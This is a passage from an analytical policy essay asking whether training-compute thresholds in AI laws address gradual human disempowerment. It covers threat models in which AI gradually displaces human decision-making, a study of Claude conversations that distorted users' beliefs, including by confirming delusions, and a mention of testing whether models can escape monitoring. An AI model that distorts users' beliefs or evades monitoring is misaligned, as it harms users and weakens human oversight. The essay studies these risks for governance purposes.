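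| Culture | Human art flourishes as a niche, while most works come from AI | People can no longer follow the culture around them, or it exploits them |
| State | Elections continue and services improve, while politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws | The state treats people as a risk to manage, and they cannot understand its laws or protest effectively |

"Gradual Disempowerment" compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

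The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment concerns how well people fare, not how much influence they have handed over. People could lose all their influence and still live comfortably if whatever made the decisions kept treating them well. Relative disempowerment is harder to detect than absolute disempowerment because incomes, growth and public services might all be improving. It is also harder to argue against. Some people would happily accept it in exchange for prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues respond that humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, but this will persuade only those who value that ability for its own sake or doubt that the good treatment would last.

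### A thousand employers

Suppose an economy has 2,000 employers that each hire 50 people a year, for a total of 100,000 hires. Every year, another 100 employers start using Model B to screen applicants, and their recruiters accept nearly all its recommendations. After ten years, 1,000 employers use it, and Model B largely determines half of all hires. Yet each employer has handed over only 50 of the 100,000 yearly decisions, or 0.05 per cent.

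When a thousand employers use Model B to hire, they apply much the same judgement, and applicants learn to write for it. An applicant whom one recruiter dislikes can no longer count on finding another with different tastes, a change that no single employer would notice. Any employer could still stop using Model B, but after ten years many would have few staff left who know how to hire without it.

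The harm in this example is the combined effect across all the employers, so an inspector who visited each one in turn, or tested Model B in a laboratory, could find that everything worked well and miss the harm.

Human influence also depends on the share of decisions people make, which can't be worked out from the number of AI decisions alone. Suppose the original 2,000 employers had never adopted Model B, but new firms using it had doubled the number of hires to 200,000. Recruiters would be making as many decisions as before, but their share would have fallen from all of them to half. A legal trigger set at a fixed number of operations, users or decisions can't detect this unless someone also measures how much people still decide.

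Timing is also a difficulty, because Model B had made no hiring decisions when its developer finished training it. A regulator who tested it then would have had to predict ten years of adoption, most of it by organisations that had no plans to use AI at the time.

No single provider causes the loss in the ordinary sense, either. If the developer withdrew Model B in the tenth year, most employers would probably switch to a rival model instead of rebuilding their recruitment departments, and the human share would barely recover. Laws usually place duties on someone whose conduct makes a difference to the outcome, but here only the combined conduct of all the providers and employers makes a difference.

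### How capable the machines would have to be

Model B can screen job applicants, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to come from "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", including research, government, art and companionship. In their conclusion, they write that it could happen "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". The two statements are consistent if many small advances add up to machines that can do almost everything. But a compute threshold might still apply to the models that complete this gradual process.

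A simplified economic model in their paper, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, makes this problem sharper. The fraction of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero, but wages rise at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete. This is likely because machines make people more productive, and their labour more valuable, as long as production still needs them for something. If real economies work this way, people do not lose influence in proportion to the work they hand over. Workers might gain bargaining power as they hand over the first half of all tasks, then lose it when they hand over the last tenth. Premise 2 is therefore too simple where it says "according to how much".

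Wages are only one source of influence, though. In the example of the thousand employers, Model B takes over decisions about who gets which job whether wages rise or fall. Ordinary systems could plausibly cause this kind of partial loss in many areas of life at once, including official correspondence, lending, news and entry-level office work. Complete and irreversible loss would require machines that match or surpass humans in nearly everything, because as long as a society needs people to run its power stations, command its forces or make its discoveries, some of them can refuse to cooperate. On present evidence, premise 2 is fairly secure for partial loss and speculative for complete loss.

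Partial loss of influence could still make complete loss more likely. A ministry that has relied on AI advice for twenty years may have no experts left who could tell it to stop doing so. Models trained with far less compute may also later match the capabilities of today's frontier models, in which case a fixed threshold could miss the models involved at the end of the process as well as those at the beginning.

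### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route to catastrophe that would not require machines to outperform people at almost everything. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but dangerous in total.

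Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have destroyed public trust, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments cannot cooperate and regional conflicts grow into wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems alone.

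The harms in Kasirzadeh's account are mostly failures and abuses, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe may work better than ever. A society could prevent all of these harms and still hand its decisions to AI. Her account therefore supports the general claim that many ordinary systems can together create a very large risk, but it gives less support to the claim that well-behaved systems reduce human influence.

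Kasirzadeh's scenario also gives thresholds a larger role. Ordinary systems make society fragile, but a cyberattack triggers the collapse, and cyberattacks are among the dangers that frontier laws address. She therefore recommends both central oversight of advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for systemic risk. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she does not try to estimate how much disruption a society could absorb before it became fragile. A regulator would need some such estimate before acting on her warning.

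### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both accounts for describing a society that moves towards disaster without resisting. He argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the mere expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

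Both accounts include some stabilising feedback, contrary to the charge that they contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and discusses when stabilising feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues consider regulation, redistribution, protest and even revolution, and explain why they think each could fail. But neither account estimates how strong resistance would be or whether it would come in time. That omission is serious because, by the accounts' own reasoning, people have the most power to resist while the economy still needs them. A general strike could paralyse a country today but might achieve little once machines did most of the work.

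There are signs that people might be willing to act early. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a survey in which 62 per cent of French people said that AI puts jobs at risk. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier victims of automation did.

But people need a grievance and a target to resist, and relative disempowerment might provide neither. Their incomes may be rising, and someone Model B rejects may never know it was involved. Jedlička himself accepts that people who depend on AI for their living could come to defend it, that a failed revolt may leave governments stronger, and that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

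His criticism is a good reason to doubt that the process would run to completion, but it does little to weaken premise 2, which concerns what happens if work and decisions pass to AI, not whether they will. Lawmakers also can't ignore the risk just because people will resist it. Resistance often succeeds by changing the law, so lawmakers would still need to know which laws would help.

### Evidence from employment

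If AI is reducing the influence people have through their work, signs of this should eventually appear in employment figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups according to how far language models could perform or assist with each occupation's tasks.

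The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay did not account for the adjustment.

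Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and interest rates. However, it narrows when they account for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations.

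*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, reports a similar pattern in France. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts have ended too, and firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. DG Trésor considers it too early to determine AI's overall effect on employment, partly because firms' adoption is still modest.

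In both countries, the change is mainly in hiring. This could weaken the resistance that Jedlička expects, since graduates who receive no offers may put it down to a bad year and, unlike workers who lose their jobs, have no one to blame. It could also reduce human influence later, because junior staff become the senior staff who know enough to overrule a machine, and a profession that stops hiring them may eventually have too few such people. That would fit the decline in investment in human skills that Kulveit and colleagues predict, though the studies do not follow people for long enough to test it.

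Employment is also a poor measure of influence. Every recruiter could keep their job while Model B chose the candidates, or a company could dismiss half its staff while the remaining managers made every decision. Steady total employment does suggest that the shift from wages to AI profits has hardly begun, but neither study examines whether governments have become less responsive. The exposure ratings also do not identify which models employers used, so these figures cannot show whether models below a compute threshold were responsible.

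### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment more directly, but in individuals. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, Claude's developer, at the time. The researchers define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate or their judgements and actions do not reflect their own values. They could rarely tell from transcripts what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

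Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Signs that a distortion had occurred were rarer, appearing in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions, such as sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people may not realise what has happened or return to say so.

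Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that people may give up influence because they like the results. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trained to score Claude's answers, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

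Sharma and colleagues extend these findings to society as a whole, suggesting that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If those partnerships win even though their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. This is plausible, but the data cannot test it because they cover a week of separate conversations and do not follow users over time. They also come from one company's consumer service, whereas an employer would run Model B inside its own software.

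The definition also excludes much of what premise 2 is about. Sharma and colleagues count deference or lost skills as disempowerment only if they lead people to false beliefs or to choices that conflict with their values. If recruiters at all 1,000 employers accepted every recommendation from an accurate Model B and were happy with the results, none of them would be disempowered by this measure.

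## What systems below the line can do and how widely they are used

The recruiters in the hiring example rely on Model B, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Premise 3 is that systems below the compute line, like Model B, can do much of the work and decision-making that people do now. The premise matters in practice only if these systems are good enough for the work and people choose them over larger models.

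The premise that capable, widely used systems fall below the line is strong for the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP but weaker for the EU's 10^25. Some of the world's leading models are probably below 10^26. Models below 10^25 can do a good deal of routine office work, but the models that businesses spend most on are probably above that figure.

### The falling cost of a given ability

Researchers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019.

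For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time t in years for a tenfold fall in the compute needed is:

6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

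An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in 15 months and 10^24 in about two and a half years.

The compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen over time, but the rate is quite uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

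| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Earlier estimate, fast end | 6.3-fold | 15 months |
| Earlier estimate, middle | 2.7-fold | 28 months |
| Earlier estimate, slow end | 1.8-fold | 48 months |

The sixfold figure is near the fast end of the earlier range, so 15 months is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. That rate may also be too fast for small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new architecture makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP. A rate measured on the largest models would therefore overstate how quickly small ones improve.

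Even under the slow estimate, the compute needed to match a given model falls substantially within a few years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to match it has halved every 14.3 months since then, a developer could now do so with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a ninth of the EU's threshold. The middle estimate gives 2.4 × 10^23, and the sixfold rate gives little more than 10^22. These figures are extrapolations, but Model B's training compute is well above all of them. GPT-4 could already draft a letter or compare a CV with a job description, so a model like Model B should manage both, though this doesn't mean it could run the department that sends the letters.

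More models are also crossing the line as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models every year even as each ability becomes available in models below it. The effect on premise 3 depends on whether people settle for a model that is good enough or keep switching to the best one they can get.

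### Why the largest investors stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. Through the "access effect", more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. Through the "performance effect", every developer gets a better model for the same money.

One conceptual model of how AI abilities spread has three groups: large investors working at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. When a new ability first becomes possible, only the large investors can produce it. As efficiency improves, the middle group can produce it too, and eventually so can the smallest. By then the large investors have moved on to something better, because the same improvements helped them. Because the model is conceptual, it doesn't include dates for these steps.

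The access effect supports premise 3. Defenders of thresholds can point to the performance effect in reply, because the most capable systems keep coming from the largest budgets, where a threshold applies. Which effect matters more depends on the job. Some jobs have what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model brings little practical benefit. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that a post office had little reason to pay for greater accuracy. Checking whether applicants hold a required licence and drafting a standard letter probably have similar ceilings, which models below the line will eventually reach.

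In other jobs, success depends on being at least slightly better than a rival. Pilz and colleagues mention algorithmic trading, litigation and the competition for people's attention. A law firm whose opponent uses the best model available has a strong reason to use it too, however good the cheaper ones have become. Pricing, one of Model B's uses, may be this kind of job in some markets but not in others. A corner shop may need only a sensible price, but two airlines competing for the same passengers may each want the better model.

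The analysis also assumes that each group uses only the models it has trained. In practice, employers mostly rent models, and a firm with ten staff can subscribe to one of the best in the world. The access effect therefore makes Model B possible but gives employers little reason to prefer it. Leading developers can also build their models into software that people already use, which makes switching inconvenient. Both points suggest that large models may take over even work that small ones could do.

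### Distillation and reinforcement learning

A distilled model is trained on the answers of a larger model, which give it worked examples that would be rare or hard to find in ordinary text. Part of its ability comes from the compute used for the larger model, so it can become more capable than its own training compute would suggest.

Developers also train small models on much more text than would make the best use of the compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models were shrinking by about 42 per cent a year relative to the most efficient size for their training compute. This works against premise 3, since it raises the training compute of small models. By the 6ND formula, a model with 27 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 62 trillion tokens. So a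 small model can reach the threshold, although it takes a lot of text.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is now a major source of ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pre-training reliably produced better models. Developers have since learned to reward models for reasoning through a problem in steps. Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding that a model without this training would need ten times the training compute to match a similar model with it on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

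The EU counts compute for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but total compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. A developer who adds a little well-designed reinforcement learning may gain as much as one who multiplies pre-training compute by ten, while barely changing the total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, worried that this would undermine laws that rely on watching a few companies with very large training runs. If ability can come from better methods, regulators will have more companies to watch and will find it harder to know which ones matter.

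### More computation for each answer

A user can also get better results from the same model by letting it do more work on a task, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying several approaches. The philosopher Toby Ord examined what this "inference scaling" does to compute thresholds. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

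effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in running compute

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would perform like one trained with 2.8 (0.7 × 4) orders of magnitude more compute. That is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. He concludes that inference scaling threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds.

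Model A took forty times as much training compute as Model B, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more. Under the rule, Model B would need 1.6 / 0.7 ≈ 2.3 orders of magnitude more running compute to close that gap, or about 200 times as much. It would produce 200,000 tokens for each answer instead of 1,000, which would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or a little over two minutes on one A100 chip at full speed. An employer choosing between two finalists could easily afford this, but a ministry answering a million letters might not want to pay for it each time.

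Ord sees plateaus as the main limit. With many techniques, performance stops improving after a certain amount of extra computation, and a model may be unable to make use of 200 times as much. But he notes that developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. He also expects extra computation to help mostly with tasks that take many steps or have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It would less obviously help with choosing whom to hire, because nobody can look up the right answer.

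Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. His essay gives his own views, not MIRI's. He compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used and found that using more tokens brought diminishing returns in every period he examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that the best performance still requires a large training run and that thresholds remain useful.

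Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree on how much extra running compute is needed to make up for less training compute. Ruiloba Portilla says that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much running compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the larger model, and Ord's rule implies the same figure (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4). Ruiloba Portilla's own example suggests a somewhat smaller increase. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10^25 FLOP achieved with 111,300, which is 14 times as many (1.2 orders of magnitude). The two disagree about how far running compute can substitute for training compute before reaching a plateau. On this evidence, it looks realistic for a model to match one trained with ten times as much compute, but doubtful that a 10^24 FLOP model could match a 10^27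 FLOP model.

In a comparison directly relevant to ordinary office work, he examined two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger took nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on a difficult test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Extra running compute may therefore help small models most in the undemanding jobs that premise 3 is mainly about. This comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and the larger one still scored higher throughout.

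Ord's second concern is that developers can train a new model on slow, careful answers so that it gives answers of that quality quickly, and then repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by learning from its own searches. Ruiloba Portilla finds no direct evidence that developers do this with language models, but he considers this concern harder to dismiss because the cost of producing the data is falling very quickly. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad benchmark index falls about 73-fold a year, although his other calculations range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

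Inference scaling also makes it harder to establish what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A regulator who tested Model B with a small token allowance could easily conclude that it was incapable of work that a customer could get from it by allowing more tokens.

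### What Anthropic disclosed

The best evidence about leading models and the 10^26 FLOP line comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning (reported in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

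So some models that were among the most capable in the world at their release were trained with less than 10^26 operations. If a threshold at that level were the only test, they would not count as frontier models. This is nearly enough to establish premise 3 against the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Some leading models could still be above 10^26, because "most" allows for exceptions, and the exceptions could be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. He guesses that several versions of the smaller Opus are below it.

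The disclosure also doesn't show that any leading model is below 10^25 FLOPs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and that this could bring more Claude models under regulation. The lower threshold could do that only if some Claude models fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

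According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also predicts that as research becomes more productive, a developer could remain at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The research as a whole may use far more compute than the amount counted for any one model. If his prediction is right, the American thresholds could fail to cover even the most capable future models, including any that could replace people in nearly every job.

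### Limiting pretraining loss instead

If training compute is becoming a weaker guide to ability, a regulator might measure the result of training instead. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed something like this two weeks before Kaplan's article. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends tracking how well a model predicts text after pre-training, which is usually measured by pretraining loss (lower is better). In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

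Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it reflects gains in training efficiency. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, a developer who uses the same compute gets a lower loss. OpenAI's own figures show how much compute totals can hide. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Ord and Caputo both wrote in 2025, before this acceleration, when many people thought progress in pre-training was running out.

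Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. He compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
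| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. That is more than twice the difference between Claude Fable 5 (169.9) and Fable 5.2 (179.4), two of the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

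The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Anyone relying on loss alone would have thought the two models could do much the same work.

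In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that at a fixed loss, the capability scores of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rose about 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier did overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If this also applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once developers could improve their models only by means other than lowering loss.

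Halving the speed of progress would still be a considerable achievement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit for that reason, but warns that better methods could accumulate unused and lead to a sudden jump if the limit were lifted. Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model, including whether it can escape monitoring, and with a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These proposals are meant to slow the most advanced systems, and may do so well. They also confirm, for premise 3, that no single measure of training shows how much of people's work a model could take over.

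### The models that businesses pay for

Many models below the EU's line are available to anyone. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. By the 6ND formula, its pre-training would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than the 300 trillion that Caputo cites as an estimate of all the text in the world. In November 2026 the software developer Simon Willison ran the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. If its pre-training used 15 trillion tokens, a typical number for leading models in early 2025, it took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with three times as much text, the model would probably be below the line.

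Organisations also have enough chips to rely on smaller models. The five best-resourced AI developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, though much of the rest may be used for other things.

Adoption surveys do not measure how widely systems below the line are used. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Gallup asks employees how often they use it, but the answers do not identify the model or its training compute. Spending data is more informative. Ramp, which issues business credit cards, uses billing data from 70,000 companies to estimate which models they pay for. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026.

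| Model family | Share of spending on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|
| Opus (five versions) | 40.8% |
| Sonnet (three versions) | 13.2% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |

The versions listed account for 63 per cent of the total. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model on the list, but companies spent three and a half times as much on Opus 4.8 alone, which had 28 per cent. Willison thinks Fable's cost made it less popular. As in the examples of Model A and Model B, the most capable model was not the most used.

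But companies did not favour the smallest model either, and Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap family, received only 1 per cent of spending. Spending understates the use of cheap models because the same money buys more tokens. If Haiku cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4.8, its 1 per cent would buy as many tokens as 5 per cent spent on Opus, which is still much less than 28 per cent.

Opus 4.8 is probably well above 10^25. Nesov guesses that models of its generation use about 450 billion parameters per token and trained on about 60 tokens for each parameter, or 27 trillion in all. The formula then gives:

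6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is based on an outsider's guesses and could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but it would have to be seven times too high for Opus 4.8 to fall below the EU's line.

The estimate is similar for an older model in the middle of Anthropic's range. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the company spent $30 million on chip time at $2 an hour, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it would have had 15 million chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A lower budget or more expensive chips could bring the figure down to the EU's line, but not far below it.

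| Model | Rough training compute | Below 10^26? | Below 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Probably not | No |
| Opus 4.8 | About 7 × 10^25 | Probably | Probably not |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably not |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | A few times 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| gpt-oss-120b | Below 10^25 | Yes | Almost certainly |

Business use of Claude therefore seems to be concentrated between the two thresholds. This weakens premise 3 against the EU's law, because these companies are probably handing most work to systems that the law presumes to carry systemic risk. It also supports Heim and Koessler's view that wide use and high training compute tend to go together.

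This evidence is narrow because Ramp's breakdown covers only one developer's paying customers. Most developers keep their training compute secret, so similar estimates for OpenAI's and Google's models would be even rougher. Such figures also exclude companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, since they don't pay a model developer. This use may be common in the high-volume work where a sub-threshold model is most attractive.

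Price matters most in that kind of work. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents to assess a job application and a small one costs 0.2 cents. An employer with 500 applicants would pay $50 or $1, and might as well use the better model because both amounts are trivial compared with a recruiter's wages. At the same prices, a government office with 100 million documents to process would pay $10 million or $200,000, and the small model might be good enough. Cheap models could therefore handle a large share of all decisions even if most organisations preferred expensive ones.

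More capable systems may also fall below the line as training becomes more efficient. If Opus 4.8 took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could match it with 10^25 FLOP about 13 months later at the sixfold rate, or about three and a half years later at the slow end of the earlier range. The abilities that businesses spent the most on in July 2026 could then become available below the EU's line between 2027 and 2030. Employers satisfied with Opus 4.8 might switch to such a model to save money, but those whose rivals used newer models would probably stay above the line.

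## The case for thresholds on training compute

Premise 4 is that rules on the largest training runs do not indirectly contain gradual disempowerment. It needs testing even if models like Model B end up doing most of the work that people hand over to AI, because a rule about Model A might still affect Model B through distillation. Defenders of thresholds have several good arguments, but most concern other dangers. The one that seriously challenges premise 4 is an argument for capping training, and none of the laws described so far includes a cap.

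### A filter for closer study

Heim and Koessler defend their crude proxy on practical grounds. A regulator cannot study every model, so it needs an easy way to choose early which ones to examine. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before the run begins. Capability tests need a finished model and a lot of expert time, and nobody knows the number of users until after release. They add that a compute threshold is hard to game, because using less compute to stay under it generally produces a weaker model.

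Training cost also rises with compute, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written when the idea was losing support in 2024, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and the expense would be "a death knell for many startups". The essay proposes two stages. Developers would test every model above the threshold for abilities such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and the government would restrict only the models that have them. If a whole generation of models passed, the government would raise the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny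 and calls for a way to update it.

Outsiders can also check the compute figure. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the European Commission on its threshold and compared two methods of estimating compute. One is the 6ND formula. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two.

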